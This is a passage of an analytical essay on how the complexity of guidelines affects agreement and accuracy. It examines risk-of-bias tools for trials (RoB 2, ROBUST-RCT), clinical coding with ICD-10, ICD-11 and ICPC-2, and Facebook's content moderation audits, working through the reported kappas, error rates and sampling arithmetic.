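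An early report of the same study, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, in *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, gives figures for the first 30 trials: a kappa of 0.27 and 34 minutes each. For the averages over all 70 to come out at 0.16 and 28 minutes, the other 40 trials must have taken about 24 minutes each, with a kappa of somewhere around 0.1. So the raters seem to have got faster with practice without agreeing more. (Kappas don't average exactly, and the later trials may have been harder.)

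RoB 2's higher figure is weak evidence that it is more reliable than the old tool, because the old tool's 0.02 came from comparing the final ratings of separate teams, while RoB 2's figure came from comparing individuals who hadn't discussed their answers.

### Adding instructions for one review

Two years later, a team with the same lead author tried adding written guidance to RoB 2. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, studied four raters reviewing cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis. The raters first applied RoB 2 to five trials, discussed the results, and wrote a document explaining how to answer the signalling questions for this disease and these treatments. They then used the document to rate all 16 trials in the review.

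| Guidance | Trials | Kappa for overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoB 2 alone | First five | −0.15 |
| RoB 2 plus the raters' own instructions | First five | 0.11 |
| RoB 2 plus the raters' own instructions | Other 11 | 0.42 |

The mean time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The first figure is much higher than the 28 minutes in the earlier study because each trial had about five results to rate.

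These results are evidence that a longer guideline is not always harder to apply. RoB 2 was already long and complex, yet raters agreed more and worked much faster when they had more instructions. This is probably because the new instructions settled questions that each rater would otherwise have had to work out for every trial.

The practice and writing took about 40 hours. Saving 127 minutes on each of 11 trials comes to about 23 hours, so if each rater spent the full 40 hours, preparation took more time than it saved. It would be worthwhile in a larger review, or if agreement matters more than time.

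As in other projects that revised their guidelines, discussion and practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice could easily explain much of the gain in speed. It explains the gain in agreement less convincingly, because the raters in the 2020 study apparently didn't improve. However, those raters hadn't discussed their disagreements.

The most impressive number, 0.42, also comes from different trials, which may have been easier to rate. On the five trials that the raters assessed both without and with the instructions, kappa reached only 0.11 with the instructions, even though the raters had already discussed those trials. Five trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure.

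Flowcharts may also help. In *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, 2026), experts marked the passages in trial reports that answered each signalling question. Their agreement on which words to mark was more than 17 percentage points higher with flowcharts than in earlier work without them. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the nine trials marked with flowcharts were different from the ten marked without them.

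### Teams that write different rules

Instructions written for one review can help its raters agree with each other without improving agreement between reviews. Raters using RoB 2 must judge whether data were available for "nearly all" participants, but they decide how many that is. Minozzi and colleagues set the threshold at 90%. In *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023) allowed at most 5% to be missing in their review of services that help older people live independently. A trial missing data for 7% of participants would meet the first team's threshold but not the second's.

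The teams also disagreed about statistical methods that fill in missing data. Minozzi's team accepted them as evidence that a result wasn't biased, but Crocker's never did. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, reviewed remote therapies for alcohol and drug problems. They accepted the simple method of counting everyone who dropped out as having relapsed, but not the more sophisticated method of estimating the missing values from other data.

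Some of this variation is sensible. People who leave an addiction trial have probably relapsed more often than those who stay, and a general guideline can't anticipate every such fact. But nothing about ageing or multiple sclerosis obviously explains the choice between 90% and 95%. Even if each team reported an excellent kappa, a reader comparing their reviews would still find similar trials with different ratings.

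Crocker and colleagues wrote some of their rules because following the guidance as they understood it gave results they didn't believe. At first they rated almost every result with missing data as high risk. This would include a trial in which 5.1% of participants had died in each group, although such small, balanced losses seemed unlikely to matter much. They added thresholds for how unbalanced the losses had to be, and an upper limit of 45% missing data, which they call arbitrary. They weren't sure the tool's developers would approve.

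They had read the guidance closely and found it too theoretical in places and not specific enough to apply. Rating each trial took 358 minutes of staff time, including both raters' work and their meeting to resolve disagreements. D'Souza and colleagues also had trouble finding answers, because the short crib sheet often lacked the detail they needed and they couldn't always tell whether to look in the full guidance or the training videos.

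Many reviewers miss RoB 2's basic rule that each result should be rated separately. Minozzi (2022) found that reviews often gave one rating to a whole trial. According to D'Souza and colleagues' summary of the figures, 69% of reviews with enough information to check followed the guidance, but only 29% of those with more than one primary outcome did. The 29% figure is more informative because a review with a single outcome could follow the rule by accident.

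### Cutting the tool to six items

Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, blame complexity for these problems. They argue that RoB 2 was designed for rigour at the expense of practicality, which made it less reliable, particularly for the junior researchers who often do the rating. Cochrane had already warned in its first guidance, in 1994, that more complex scoring systems took longer and hadn't been shown to be more reliable.

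Their alternative, ROBUST-RCT, has six core items and eight optional ones. Each core item has two steps. For blinding, a rater first decides whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, then whether that is likely to have distorted the result. A team can give the first step to junior members and the second to somebody more experienced.

The panel was more likely to list an item if non-experts could judge it easily. It originally included an item on intention-to-treat analysis, which means counting patients in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received. Four of the first five junior testers got it wrong, so the panel dropped it from the core items and moved part of it into the item on missing data. Later testers consistently got the core items right.

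Part of that success comes from removing the hardest question, which raises scores even if raters are no better at applying the rules. But a question that four out of five people get wrong doesn't protect a review from bias, so it is worth including only for teams that can apply it.

The new tool is simpler, but its manual, Clarity Research's *Risk Of Bias instrument for Use in SysTematic reviews-for Randomized Controlled Trials*, still takes 36 pages to cover the six core items and the optional ones. Much of it consists of the specific rulings that users of RoB 2 had wanted. For example, if a report says only that patients were "randomly allocated", the rater answers "probably no" to whether the method was adequate, but "probably yes" if the report also mentions allocating patients in blocks.

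Two people can easily apply that rule and agree. It is less clear whether the rule identifies badly randomised trials, because the rating depends on what the report happens to mention. RoB 2's guidance gives nearly the opposite answer in some cases. Under it, raters should usually assume that the randomisation was sound if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and the journal had a strict word limit. This is probably a better guess about such a trial, but raters have to know which units are experienced, and they won't all have the same ones in mind.

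### What the simpler rules lose

Jonathan Sterne, who led the work on RoB 2, calls ROBUST-RCT a "backwards step". His talk *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials* (Sterne, 2025) gives the example of a heart disease trial that compared an early procedure to open the arteries with more conservative treatment. During the trial, 40% of the conservative group had the procedure anyway. This fits ROBUST-RCT's definition of an additional treatment that could influence the outcome, so a rater might mark the trial down. But if the question is which treatment doctors should start with, the later procedures are part of what happens when doctors start conservatively and don't necessarily bias the answer. The junior testers got a similar distinction wrong.

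Sterne also objects to rating missing data by percentage, as ROBUST-RCT does when teams rate trials individually. One trial could lose 20% of its patients because a clinic closed, with little effect on the result, while another could lose 6% because the drug made them ill. A threshold between those two figures would misrate both trials. This is a good argument against thresholds, but it supports RoB 2 less than it seems to, because Crocker's and Minozzi's teams ended up inventing their own.

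Pacheco and Riera point out that ROBUST-RCT resembles Cochrane's original tool, which also used simple questions and had poor agreement between raters, and they wonder whether the old problems will return. ROBUST-RCT's 36 pages of rulings are a reason to expect better agreement.

### Comparing the tools

*Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first reliability figures for ROBUST-RCT, although its main question was whether language models could do the rating. Three medical students rated nine drug trials using the manual. Their kappa before discussion was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.68).

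The 0.49 is much higher than the 0.16 for experienced raters using RoB 2, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 0.16 is for a single overall rating, which ROBUST-RCT doesn't have. The 0.49 pools the ratings on all six items, and pooling can raise kappa considerably. For example, if two raters each call 90% of trials low risk on one item and 90% high risk on another, choosing the exceptions at random, kappa is zero for each item. Pooling the two items raises it to 0.64, only because both raters know that one item usually gets a low rating and the other a high one.

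The students also had only the published articles to work from, and with the manual's example thresholds, rating the missing-data item was mostly arithmetic. Vidor and colleagues describe their result as comparable to those for RoB 2, and nine trials could not support a much stronger claim.

No study published up to late 2026 seems to have had people rate the same trials with both RoB 2 and ROBUST-RCT. Such a study would need to randomly assign raters to one of the two tools. Ideally, a third group would use RoB 2 with added instructions, because Minozzi's results suggest that a lack of specific rulings may be a bigger problem than the number of questions.

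Even that would measure only reliability, not whether the ratings are right. Sterne and colleagues define bias as a systematic difference from what a large, flawless trial would find, so validity could be tested too. Researchers could collect small trials whose questions a much larger and better trial later answered, have people rate the small ones without knowing the later results, and see which tool's ratings better predict the size of the small trials' errors. If RoB 2 predicted the errors better despite its lower agreement, that would justify the distinctions Sterne wants to keep.

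## Clinical coding accuracy and the complexity of the code book

RoB 2 has 22 questions, and raters must work through many of them for every result. Clinical coders use a guideline with thousands of entries, but nearly all of them are irrelevant to any one patient. Coding data can therefore help test the earlier suggestion that the number of rules that apply to a case matters more than the total number of rules in the guideline.

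### From patient record to code

Coders work on a patient's record once the patient has left hospital, and the hospital uses the codes for billing and statistics. Most health systems take these codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The tenth revision, ICD-10, has three volumes, which Zafirah, Nur and colleagues (2018), in *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, list as the classification itself, a user's guide and an alphabetical index. The work goes roughly like this:

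1. Read the discharge summary, and sometimes the full case notes, and decide which conditions to report.
2. Look up each condition in the index, which points to a code.
3. Check the code in the main list, including any notes on what it covers and excludes.
4. Apply the official rules, for example on which diagnosis counts as the main one. This choice often affects what the hospital gets paid.

Longer codes are more specific. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (Misset, Nakache and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of N17, which means acute kidney failure. A fourth character adds the mechanism, as in N17.0 for damage to the kidney's tubules.

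ICD-10 has more than 14,000 classes, according to de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, and national versions such as the American ICD-10-CM are larger. Misset and colleagues put ICD-10 at around 52,000 codes, so the count depends on the edition and on what one counts. The International Classification of Primary Care, ICPC-2, has only about 1,300.

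The index to a list of codes can be much larger than the list itself. De Almeida and colleagues built a search tool for ICPC-2 with 73,563 terms, or more than 50 per code, because doctors and patients have many names for the same complaint. The official rules vary in length between countries because countries add their own instructions to the international ones.

A coder who finds the right index entry may still have to choose between several codes. In ICPC-2, chest pain has separate codes for pain from the heart, the muscles and the lungs, and a fourth for pain of unknown origin. The coder has to work out which of these the record supports.

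### The ICD-11 pilot in China

The eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in 2022 and is fully digital. Coders choose a main code (a "stem code") in the software and, for many conditions, add codes for details such as the cause, which is called postcoordination. Postcoordination makes coding more complex, and because only some cases need it, the added complexity is easy to isolate.

*Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a pilot in 59 leading Chinese hospitals. Coders took a two-day online course and then an exam in which they coded 25 short case descriptions. The researchers analysed the answers of 58 coders, one chosen at random from each hospital that took part in the exam.

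| Measure | 7 cases needing one code | 18 cases needing added detail codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole answer correct | 91.4% | 79.1% |
| Main code correct | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Coders found the main code almost as often in the complex cases as in the simple ones. In the complex cases where they found it, about 14% of their answers were wrong solely because of errors in the added codes.

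Among the errors with additional codes, coders left out a required code in 66.4%, chose a wrong one in 30.9%, and included an unnecessary one in 2.6%. There were about 100 omissions in 1,450 answers.

Three of the cases suggest what coders leave out:

| Case | Coders who left out the code for the cause |
| --- | --- |
| Toxic megacolon due to ulcerative colitis | 10.3% |
| Gastritis due to IgA vasculitis | 15.5% |
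| Mild dementia due to late-onset Alzheimer's disease | 31% |

In the dementia case, the code's title already mentions Alzheimer's disease, but a coding note requires a separate code for Alzheimer's. That extra code looks redundant, which may explain why coders omitted it two or three times as often as the other two. This fits the prediction that people skip counterintuitive rules, although three cases are too few to establish it.

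The software may have contributed to these omissions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a search for the gastritis or megacolon case returned a term that matched the description exactly. Coders could easily have thought that selecting this term was enough, when they still had to add a code for the cause. If so, a better software prompt might prevent more omissions than another day of training.

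Accuracy was only 51.7% on a case of hearing loss from a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. A correct answer had three parts: the harm, its cause and how the cause led to the harm. The question included an instruction to use all three. Even so, of the 47 coders who coded the harm correctly, 17 omitted or miscoded at least one of the other parts. They must have known the rule existed, so they either didn't know how to apply it or lost track of a part.

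With only 25 cases, a single hard one can change the result a lot. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 100% across cases, so just nine coders got the hardest one fully right. That case must be one of the 18 complex ones, because the seven simple cases averaged 91.4%. Without it, accuracy on the remaining complex cases would be about 83%, and the gap between simple and complex cases would shrink from 12 points to under nine. The published confidence interval for alpha over all 25 cases is very narrow (0.788 to 0.796), but another 25 cases could easily give an alpha well outside it.

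The complex cases might also have been harder for reasons other than the added codes, though the similar accuracy on main codes is some evidence against this. A stronger test would be to give two groups of coders the same cases and ask only one group for the details. That would also show whether having to add details makes people worse at choosing the main code.

Accuracy may well be lower in real work than in the exam. The exam cases were short statements, so coders didn't have to find the diagnosis in pages of notes, and the hospital that trained the coders also set the correct answers. The 82.9% overall accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report comes from this exam, not from an audit of the 3.7 million diagnoses that coders assigned ICD-11 codes to during the two-month pilot. They cite two other studies of ICD-11 that found accuracy of 71.6% and 74.2%. In a third, reliability was 0.67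 for the first four characters of the code but only 0.25 for the full code.

### Agreement at each level of detail

The same decline occurs in ICD-10 as codes get longer. In Saxony, Germany, 209 general practitioners recorded the problems of 8,877 patients, and two raters independently coded those problems. In another German study, 27 hospital medical managers and 13 coding specialists coded discharge letters.

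| What people coded | Kappa, chapter | Kappa, three characters | Kappa, full code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New problems in general practice | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Long-term problems in general practice | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Discharge letters, medical managers | 0.71 | | 0.27 |
| Discharge letters, coding specialists | 0.72 | | 0.42 |

Even the specialists chose the same full code for the main diagnosis only 46.8% of the time, though they agreed on the chapter 80.8% of the time. They did better than the managers on full codes but only slightly better on chapters, so expertise seems to help mainly with fine distinctions. However, the two groups coded different numbers of letters, and the letters may not have been equally difficult.

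Coding for official statistics is also inconsistent. *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010) compared how two government offices coded the same 372 death certificates. They agreed on the three-character code for 56% of the certificates and on the chapter for 78.2%. Accuracy also falls as codes become more detailed. *Kodierübungen im Medizinstudium* (Stausberg and Lehmann, 2005) compared students' codes with a reference and found that 91.5% were in the right chapter but only 59.3% were completely correct.

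Some of this decline is inevitable, as it is when word senses are fine rather than merged. A hospital whose payment depends on the full code needs the extra characters, although somebody counting heart disease deaths can ignore them.

The general practice kappas probably also understate agreement on full codes in everyday use. They appear to be averages across codes, so a code that raters used twice counts as much as one they used hundreds of times. If so, agreement would be higher for a typical patient, who has a common complaint.

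### Smaller code lists

If the size of the list is the problem, coders should agree with each other more when they use a shorter one. Frese, Herrmann and colleagues (2012), in *Inter-rater reliability of the ICPC-2 in a German general practice setting*, tested this by having two raters code the same 8,877 patients with the shorter ICPC-2. Average kappa for individual codes was 0.48 for new problems and 0.53 for long-term ones, well above the figures for full ICD-10 codes. The shorter list cut the time needed to code the patient's reason for coming from 96 seconds to 69, but saved only three to six seconds on coding the problems themselves.

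Frese and colleagues warn that the two systems are too different to compare single codes directly. The systems' chapters are easier to compare, since ICPC-2 has 17 and the ICD-10 analysis covered 21. ICPC-2 also did better at the chapter level, with an average kappa of 0.80 for new problems, compared with 0.68 for ICD-10. A difference of four chapters is unlikely to explain that gap, so ICPC-2 probably also has boundaries that suit general practice better.

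The raters used only 13.6% of ICD-10's codes for these patients, compared with 30% to 47% of ICPC-2's, so they didn't need most of the longer list. But a short list can leave out codes that coders do need. Frese and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which doctors departed from ICPC-2 because it lacked many important diagnoses.

Coders can still disagree when they work from a shortlist. French intensive care societies selected 662 ICD-10 codes for their specialty, and Misset and colleagues had two trained doctors recode 100 records that the treating doctor had already coded. All three agreed on only 18% of the codes that any of them used, and their overall kappa was 0.26. Misset and colleagues suspect that 662 codes may still be too many.

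The number of codes can't be the whole explanation. The most common code was for acute respiratory failure, which every intensive care doctor must know, yet agreement on it between the treating doctor and the recoders had a kappa of only about 0.26. More than half of all the codes were each reported by only one of the three doctors. Some of these were presumably close to a code that another doctor chose, but many must reflect disagreement about which of a very sick patient's problems to report at all. A rule on when to report respiratory failure might resolve some of that disagreement, but a shorter list of codes would not.

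Agreement was better on broader codes. For septicaemia in general, kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.69 to 0.77.

The best results come from a code list made for a narrow purpose. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* describes 105 codes for the diagnoses that doctors type into their records. Two raters reached a kappa of at least 0.81 on 69 of them. But they were coding diagnoses already written in a few words, so they didn't have to make most of the decisions on which the intensive care doctors disagreed.

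### What audits measure

An audit compares a hospital's codes with an expert's. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, cite a systematic review in which median accuracy was 83.2%, with individual results from 50.5% to 97.8%. Audits in Malaysian teaching hospitals cover much of that range:

| | Zafirah and colleagues | Azzeri and colleagues |
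| --- | --- | --- |
| Records | 464, from 2013 | 445, from 2023 |
| Main diagnoses correct | 50.2% | 76.4% |
| Who set the reference | One senior coder, with experts checking the result | A medical officer and a coding expert, with a third person to settle disputes |
| What they read | Full case notes | Discharge summary |

The Malaysian audits used reference standards too different to show that coding improved by 26 points in ten years. When the reference coder reads the full notes, important omissions from the summary lead to errors counted against the hospital's coder, but most of these errors go uncounted when the reference coder also works from the summary. The later audit was also more careful in one respect, since its reviewers chose their codes without seeing the original codes.

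Zafirah and colleagues found errors in the main diagnosis of 49.8% of records and in the secondary diagnoses of 81.3%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a record has only one main diagnosis but can have many secondary ones. If every record had five secondary diagnoses, and coders got each right 72% of the time independently, about 81% of records would contain at least one secondary error. Secondary diagnoses could therefore produce errors in a much larger share of records even if each one is easier to code than a main diagnosis.

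Experts also disagree with each other. In *Consistency and Reliability of MDK Expertise Examining the Encoding*, pairs of independent auditors who reviewed German hospitals' codes reached the same result on 73.6% of 254 questions. In most of the other cases, according to the study, the rules allowed either answer. The 254 questions may have been harder than average, since auditors tend to look at doubtful cases. Still, when a coder matches a single auditor 76% of the time, some of the remaining 24% is surely legitimate disagreement.

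### Coder errors and poor records

A coder can apply every rule correctly and still produce a wrong code if the doctor's summary is vague. Azzeri and colleagues called a summary complete if it stated the main diagnosis in full, without abbreviations or vague entries such as "fever". Coders correctly coded 81.4% of records with a complete summary and about 40% of the rest.

That difference is large, but only 53 of the 445 summaries were incomplete, and coders made 73 of their 105 errors on complete ones. If the incomplete summaries had been as easy to code as the rest, overall accuracy would have risen from 76.4% to only about 81%. Better summaries would therefore prevent perhaps a fifth of the errors in this hospital. The others must come from the coders, the rules, the reference or some flaw in the record that this definition of "complete" misses. The reference is also least reliable for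 the incomplete records, because the reviewers had to guess at the diagnosis too.

The same audit found no significant effect of coders' education or length of service, but with only four coders it could hardly have detected one. Records that took four days or more to code were coded less accurately than quicker ones (68.5% against 79.4%), perhaps because coders put off the difficult ones.

Tsopra, Peckham and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of three discharge coding methods*, separated the effect of the record from the effect of the coding more directly, by having the same 107 respiratory patients in Leeds coded from different material. Each patient's own consultant worked with a coder to produce the reference codes.

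| Material | Codes not exactly right | Codes missing | Main diagnosis exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discharge summary alone | 70% | 52% | 35% |
| Summary and case notes | 58% | 41% | 50% |
| Summary, with a doctor's help | 60% | 41% | 43% |

Access to the notes reduced omissions by 11 points, while the share of plainly wrong codes stayed at 5% to 6%. Different coders worked with and without the notes, which could have affected the comparison. But the coder who used only the summaries had helped make the reference a few weeks earlier. That should have raised the score for summaries, so the notes probably helped at least as much as the figures suggest.

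Coders missed a lot even when they had the notes. Some of what they missed may have been things the consultant knew from treating the patient but never wrote down. But a doctor who had never met the patient improved the result nearly as much as the notes did, so much of the missing information was probably in the summary, where someone with medical training could recognise it.

Omissions may increase with workload. Hennessy, Quan and colleagues (2010), in *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?*, studied 59 coders at four hospitals in Calgary. Between 2002 and 2006, the number of records they coded each year rose 48%, from 69,613 to 102,842, but the average number of diagnoses per record fell from 5.2 to 3.9, so the total number of diagnoses rose by only about 11%.

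Hurried coders who leave out minor conditions would produce this pattern, but so would more patients with simpler illnesses. Accuracy by year would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Hennessy and colleagues don't report it. They did compare part of the data with nurses' reviews of the charts. How well the coding agreed with the reviews was not consistently related to whether coders worked full time or how many records they had handled.

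### The American office-visit rules

In 2021 the United States simplified its rules for billing visits to a doctor's office. Each visit gets a level, and higher levels pay more. Doctors used to justify the level partly by documenting set amounts of the patient's history and examination. *Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics* explains that the level now depends on the complexity of the visit or the total time spent that day.

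This could have been a good natural experiment, because the rules became simpler for the whole country at once. But no published study seems to have audited office visits by the same method before and after the change, which the experiment would require.

The largest study, *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change*, tracked 303,547 clinicians from September 2020 to April 2021, recording the levels they billed, the length of their notes and the time they spent on records. It did not measure coding accuracy. Tassavor, Shah and Ungar (2021), in *Dermatology Resident Billing and the Impact of 2021 Evaluation and Management Coding*, found that trainee dermatologists at one institution billed 13% more visits at level 4 and 20% fewer at level 2.

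Neither result is strong evidence about accuracy, because the correct level changed along with the rules. The same visit could correctly be coded as level 3 in December and level 4 in January. De Almeida and colleagues cite a similar case from England, where new guidelines on coding sepsis changed the estimated death rate without any change in patient outcomes.

National audit figures allow only a rough comparison. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, audits its payments. In 2012, 14.0% of payments for visits of all kinds were improper, according to AAPC's *E/M Errors Top Medicare's List of Improperly Billed Codes in 2012*. The figure was 10.3% in the 2024 report, according to *Evaluation & Management Services*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Incorrect coding accounted for about half of the 2024 figure, and missing documents and other problems accounted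 for the rest.

The fall of nearly four points is weak evidence that the new rules helped. The figures include hospital visits, which had separate rule changes in 2023, and much else changed over the 12 years. Medicare's overall improper payment rate also fell in a single year from 7.66% (CMS, *2024 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data*, 2024) to 6.55% (CMS, *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data*, 2025), so a drop of more than a point can happen without new office-visit rules.

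Smaller audits don't fill the gap. The trade publication ICD10monitor's *Deep Dive into E&M Coding* describes chart reviews from 2021 that found the rise in higher-level visits justified, but there is no audit of earlier visits to compare them with. The otolaryngology audits have the same limitation because they began after the new rules came in.

In *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing*, trainee dermatologists took a course on coding. Errors in their procedure codes fell from 21.9% to 3.7% afterwards, but their accuracy on visit levels stayed at about 44%. Someone who has removed a mole can look up the code for it, but choosing a visit level means judging how complex the visit was, and the course seems to have done little to improve that judgement.

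A fair test of the new rules is still possible. Researchers could take notes from old visits, randomly assign coders to apply either the old or the new rules, and have experts decide the reference codes under each set of rules. Coders using the new rules would have to judge by complexity, since old notes often won't record the total time.

### An AI coding aid

Another approach is to narrow the coder's search for codes without changing the rules. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a tool that reads a discharge summary and suggests five to seven ICD-10 codes. Fifteen Norwegian and Swedish coders each coded ten long notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. One group had the tool only for the short notes and the other only for the long ones.

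| Notes | Median time without the tool | Median time with it | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds (46%) per long note but made no significant difference to the time spent on short ones. The differences in accuracy weren't significant either. Overall, coders were right on 103 of 150 answers with the tool and 92 of 150 without it, so a real gain of several percentage points is quite possible.

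The 46% is probably too high. All the notes were in Swedish, and five of the six people who had the tool for the long notes were Swedish, while six of the nine people in the other group were Norwegian. The trial assigned people to groups by simple alternation, which did nothing to prevent this imbalance with so few participants.

The mostly Swedish group was also faster on the short notes, which it coded without the tool. If that group was faster by the same proportion on short and long notes, and the tool saved the same proportion of time on both, the medians imply a saving of about 27%. The tool may help more with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues expected, and so save more than 27% on those, but the trial can't separate that effect from a difference between the groups.

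The tool covered only digestive diseases, with 415 codes, a small part of ICD-10. Even when it narrowed these to a handful of suggestions, coders disagreed with the reference on nearly a third of notes. In earlier technical tests, the tool's top five suggestions scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed codes and false ones, so the right code was probably on the screen most of the time. Some coders may have chosen badly among the suggestions. But the reference came from one senior coder, who discussed only the difficult notes with a colleague, and another expert might have agreed with the participants on some of the disputed notes.

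## Content moderation under detailed and changing rules

Facebook's moderators often had less than 30 seconds for a post, and a rule they learned one week might not apply the next. The coders in the Scandinavian trial spent a few minutes on each discharge summary, and their code list didn't change while they worked. Most of the evidence about the moderators comes from interviews, leaked documents and Facebook's own statements. It is less systematic than the coding audits, but it shows people using a very long guideline every day.

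### Moderating for Facebook in 2019

For The Verge, Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor with about 1,000 people moderating Facebook and Instagram in Phoenix, Arizona. Their rules came from several places:

- Facebook's public community standards.
- A longer internal version with more detail on difficult subjects.
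- "Known Questions", a 15,000-word supplement on awkward cases. Moderators had to cross-reference it daily until 2018, when Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines to make it easier to search.
- Official changes every other Wednesday, and guidance on developing stories almost every day.

One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, spent under 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. Reading the 15,000 words once would take about an hour, so he must have worked mostly from memory.

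In theory, he had some time to look things up. Even 400 posts at 30 seconds each take three hours and 20 minutes, less than half of an eight-hour shift. He could also raise his hand and ask a colleague who knew the policy better. But this took time, and managers asked him to explain himself if his daily count fell into the 200s. Cognizant also banned pens and paper to protect users' privacy, so moderators couldn't keep their own notes on the rules at their desks.

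Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice president of operations, says in *Hard Questions* that reviewers had no quotas and should take the time they needed. Newton agrees that Miguel had no quota. Even without a quota, managers can discourage people from checking a rule by monitoring and questioning how much they review.

Moderators had to decide whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which rule it broke. Correctly removing a post but citing the wrong rule counted as an error. This could be hard to avoid, because a single post can contain an ethnic slur, a sexual insult and a threat. A second set of rules ranked the violations to determine which one a moderator should choose.

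### What the accuracy score measures

Facebook wanted its contractors to reach 95% accuracy. Cognizant never stayed at that level for long, and was at around 92% when Newton wrote. To measure accuracy, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions Miguel made each week. A quality checker at Cognizant reviewed them, and Facebook employees then reviewed some of the checker's decisions.

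A sample of 55 is small for judging one person. At 92% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 55) ≈ 0.07

Miguel could therefore score 92% in a week when his accuracy over all 1,500 decisions was anything from about 85% to 99%. With 55 audited decisions, three errors are enough to put a score below 95%:

| Moderator's true accuracy | Weeks with a score below 95% |
| --- | --- |
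| 90% | 92% |
| 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 98% | 10% |

A moderator whose true accuracy is exactly at the 95% target will score below it in about half of all weeks. According to Newton, falling below the target put moderators' jobs at risk. Averaging four weeks would reduce the margin of error to under four points, which is still more than the three-point gap between 92% and the target.

The score for the whole site is much more precise. If auditors checked 55 decisions from each of 1,000 moderators, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a point. So Cognizant really was missing the target, even though one moderator's score for a single week is weak evidence of whether that moderator was responsible.

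Miguel raised a different objection. He told Newton that accuracy was "only judged by agreement", so if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. Reviewers can agree with each other without following the rules. Having Facebook's own staff check some of the audits helps if they know the rules better than the contractors do.

Several other things push the score up or down:

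- Counting wrong reasons as errors makes it lower than the share of posts that moderators rightly removed or left up.
- Appeals raise it. Moderators can contest a decision that an auditor marked wrong, but have no reason to contest one that the auditor mistakenly marked right.
- Easy posts raise it too. A policy manager in Phoenix told Newton that most of what moderators saw was mild. If 80% of posts are easy and moderators get 99% of those right, an overall score of 92% means they get only 64% of the rest right.

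Outside experts who reviewed the audit for Facebook had a better opinion of it. According to Plumb's summary in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, they found it well designed "if executed as described" and recommended publishing how accurate enforcement was. Facebook had been reluctant to do that. In a June 2018 interview for Vice's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators*, a spokesperson said that no accuracy figure would ever satisfy people, because each error affects someone.

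The figures that did come out are hard to reconcile. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that moderators made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases (quoted in Barrett 2020, *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*). Three months earlier, Vice's *The Impossible Job* had reported that Facebook was aiming for an error rate below 1%, and one moderator said there were consequences for falling below 98% accuracy. These figures may be based on different contractors, kinds of post or definitions of an error. Barrett cites three million reported posts a day, so an error rate of 10% would mean 300,000 mistakes daily.

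### Detailed rules and individual judgement

Facebook wrote so many rules to make reviewers' decisions consistent. Silver argues that two people reviewing the same post should always reach the same decision, and that judgements can vary "if policies aren't sufficiently prescriptive". Monika Bickert, who ran the policy team, told Vice that reviewers in California and Dublin might disagree about what was hateful, so Facebook gave them criteria to tick off.

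Facebook had also tried less detailed rules. Dave Willner, its first head of content policy, recalled a single page of prohibitions that told moderators to take down anything that made them uncomfortable. Facebook later tested telling moderators to use their own judgement, and pairs of moderators working independently often disagreed. Willner gave Vice no figures, but the result is believable, since a one-sentence definition did no better than personal opinion in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

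Detailed rules also have drawbacks. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, told Vice that the company could add an exception to a rule, which might cause more errors, or keep the rule simple and handle unusual cases less well. Facebook (2019) published a civil rights audit by outside lawyers and campaigners, who thought that the company's size and its wish for consistency made the policies blunter. Reviewers couldn't override the wording when a post broke the spirit of a rule but not its text, although they could send it to someone more senior.

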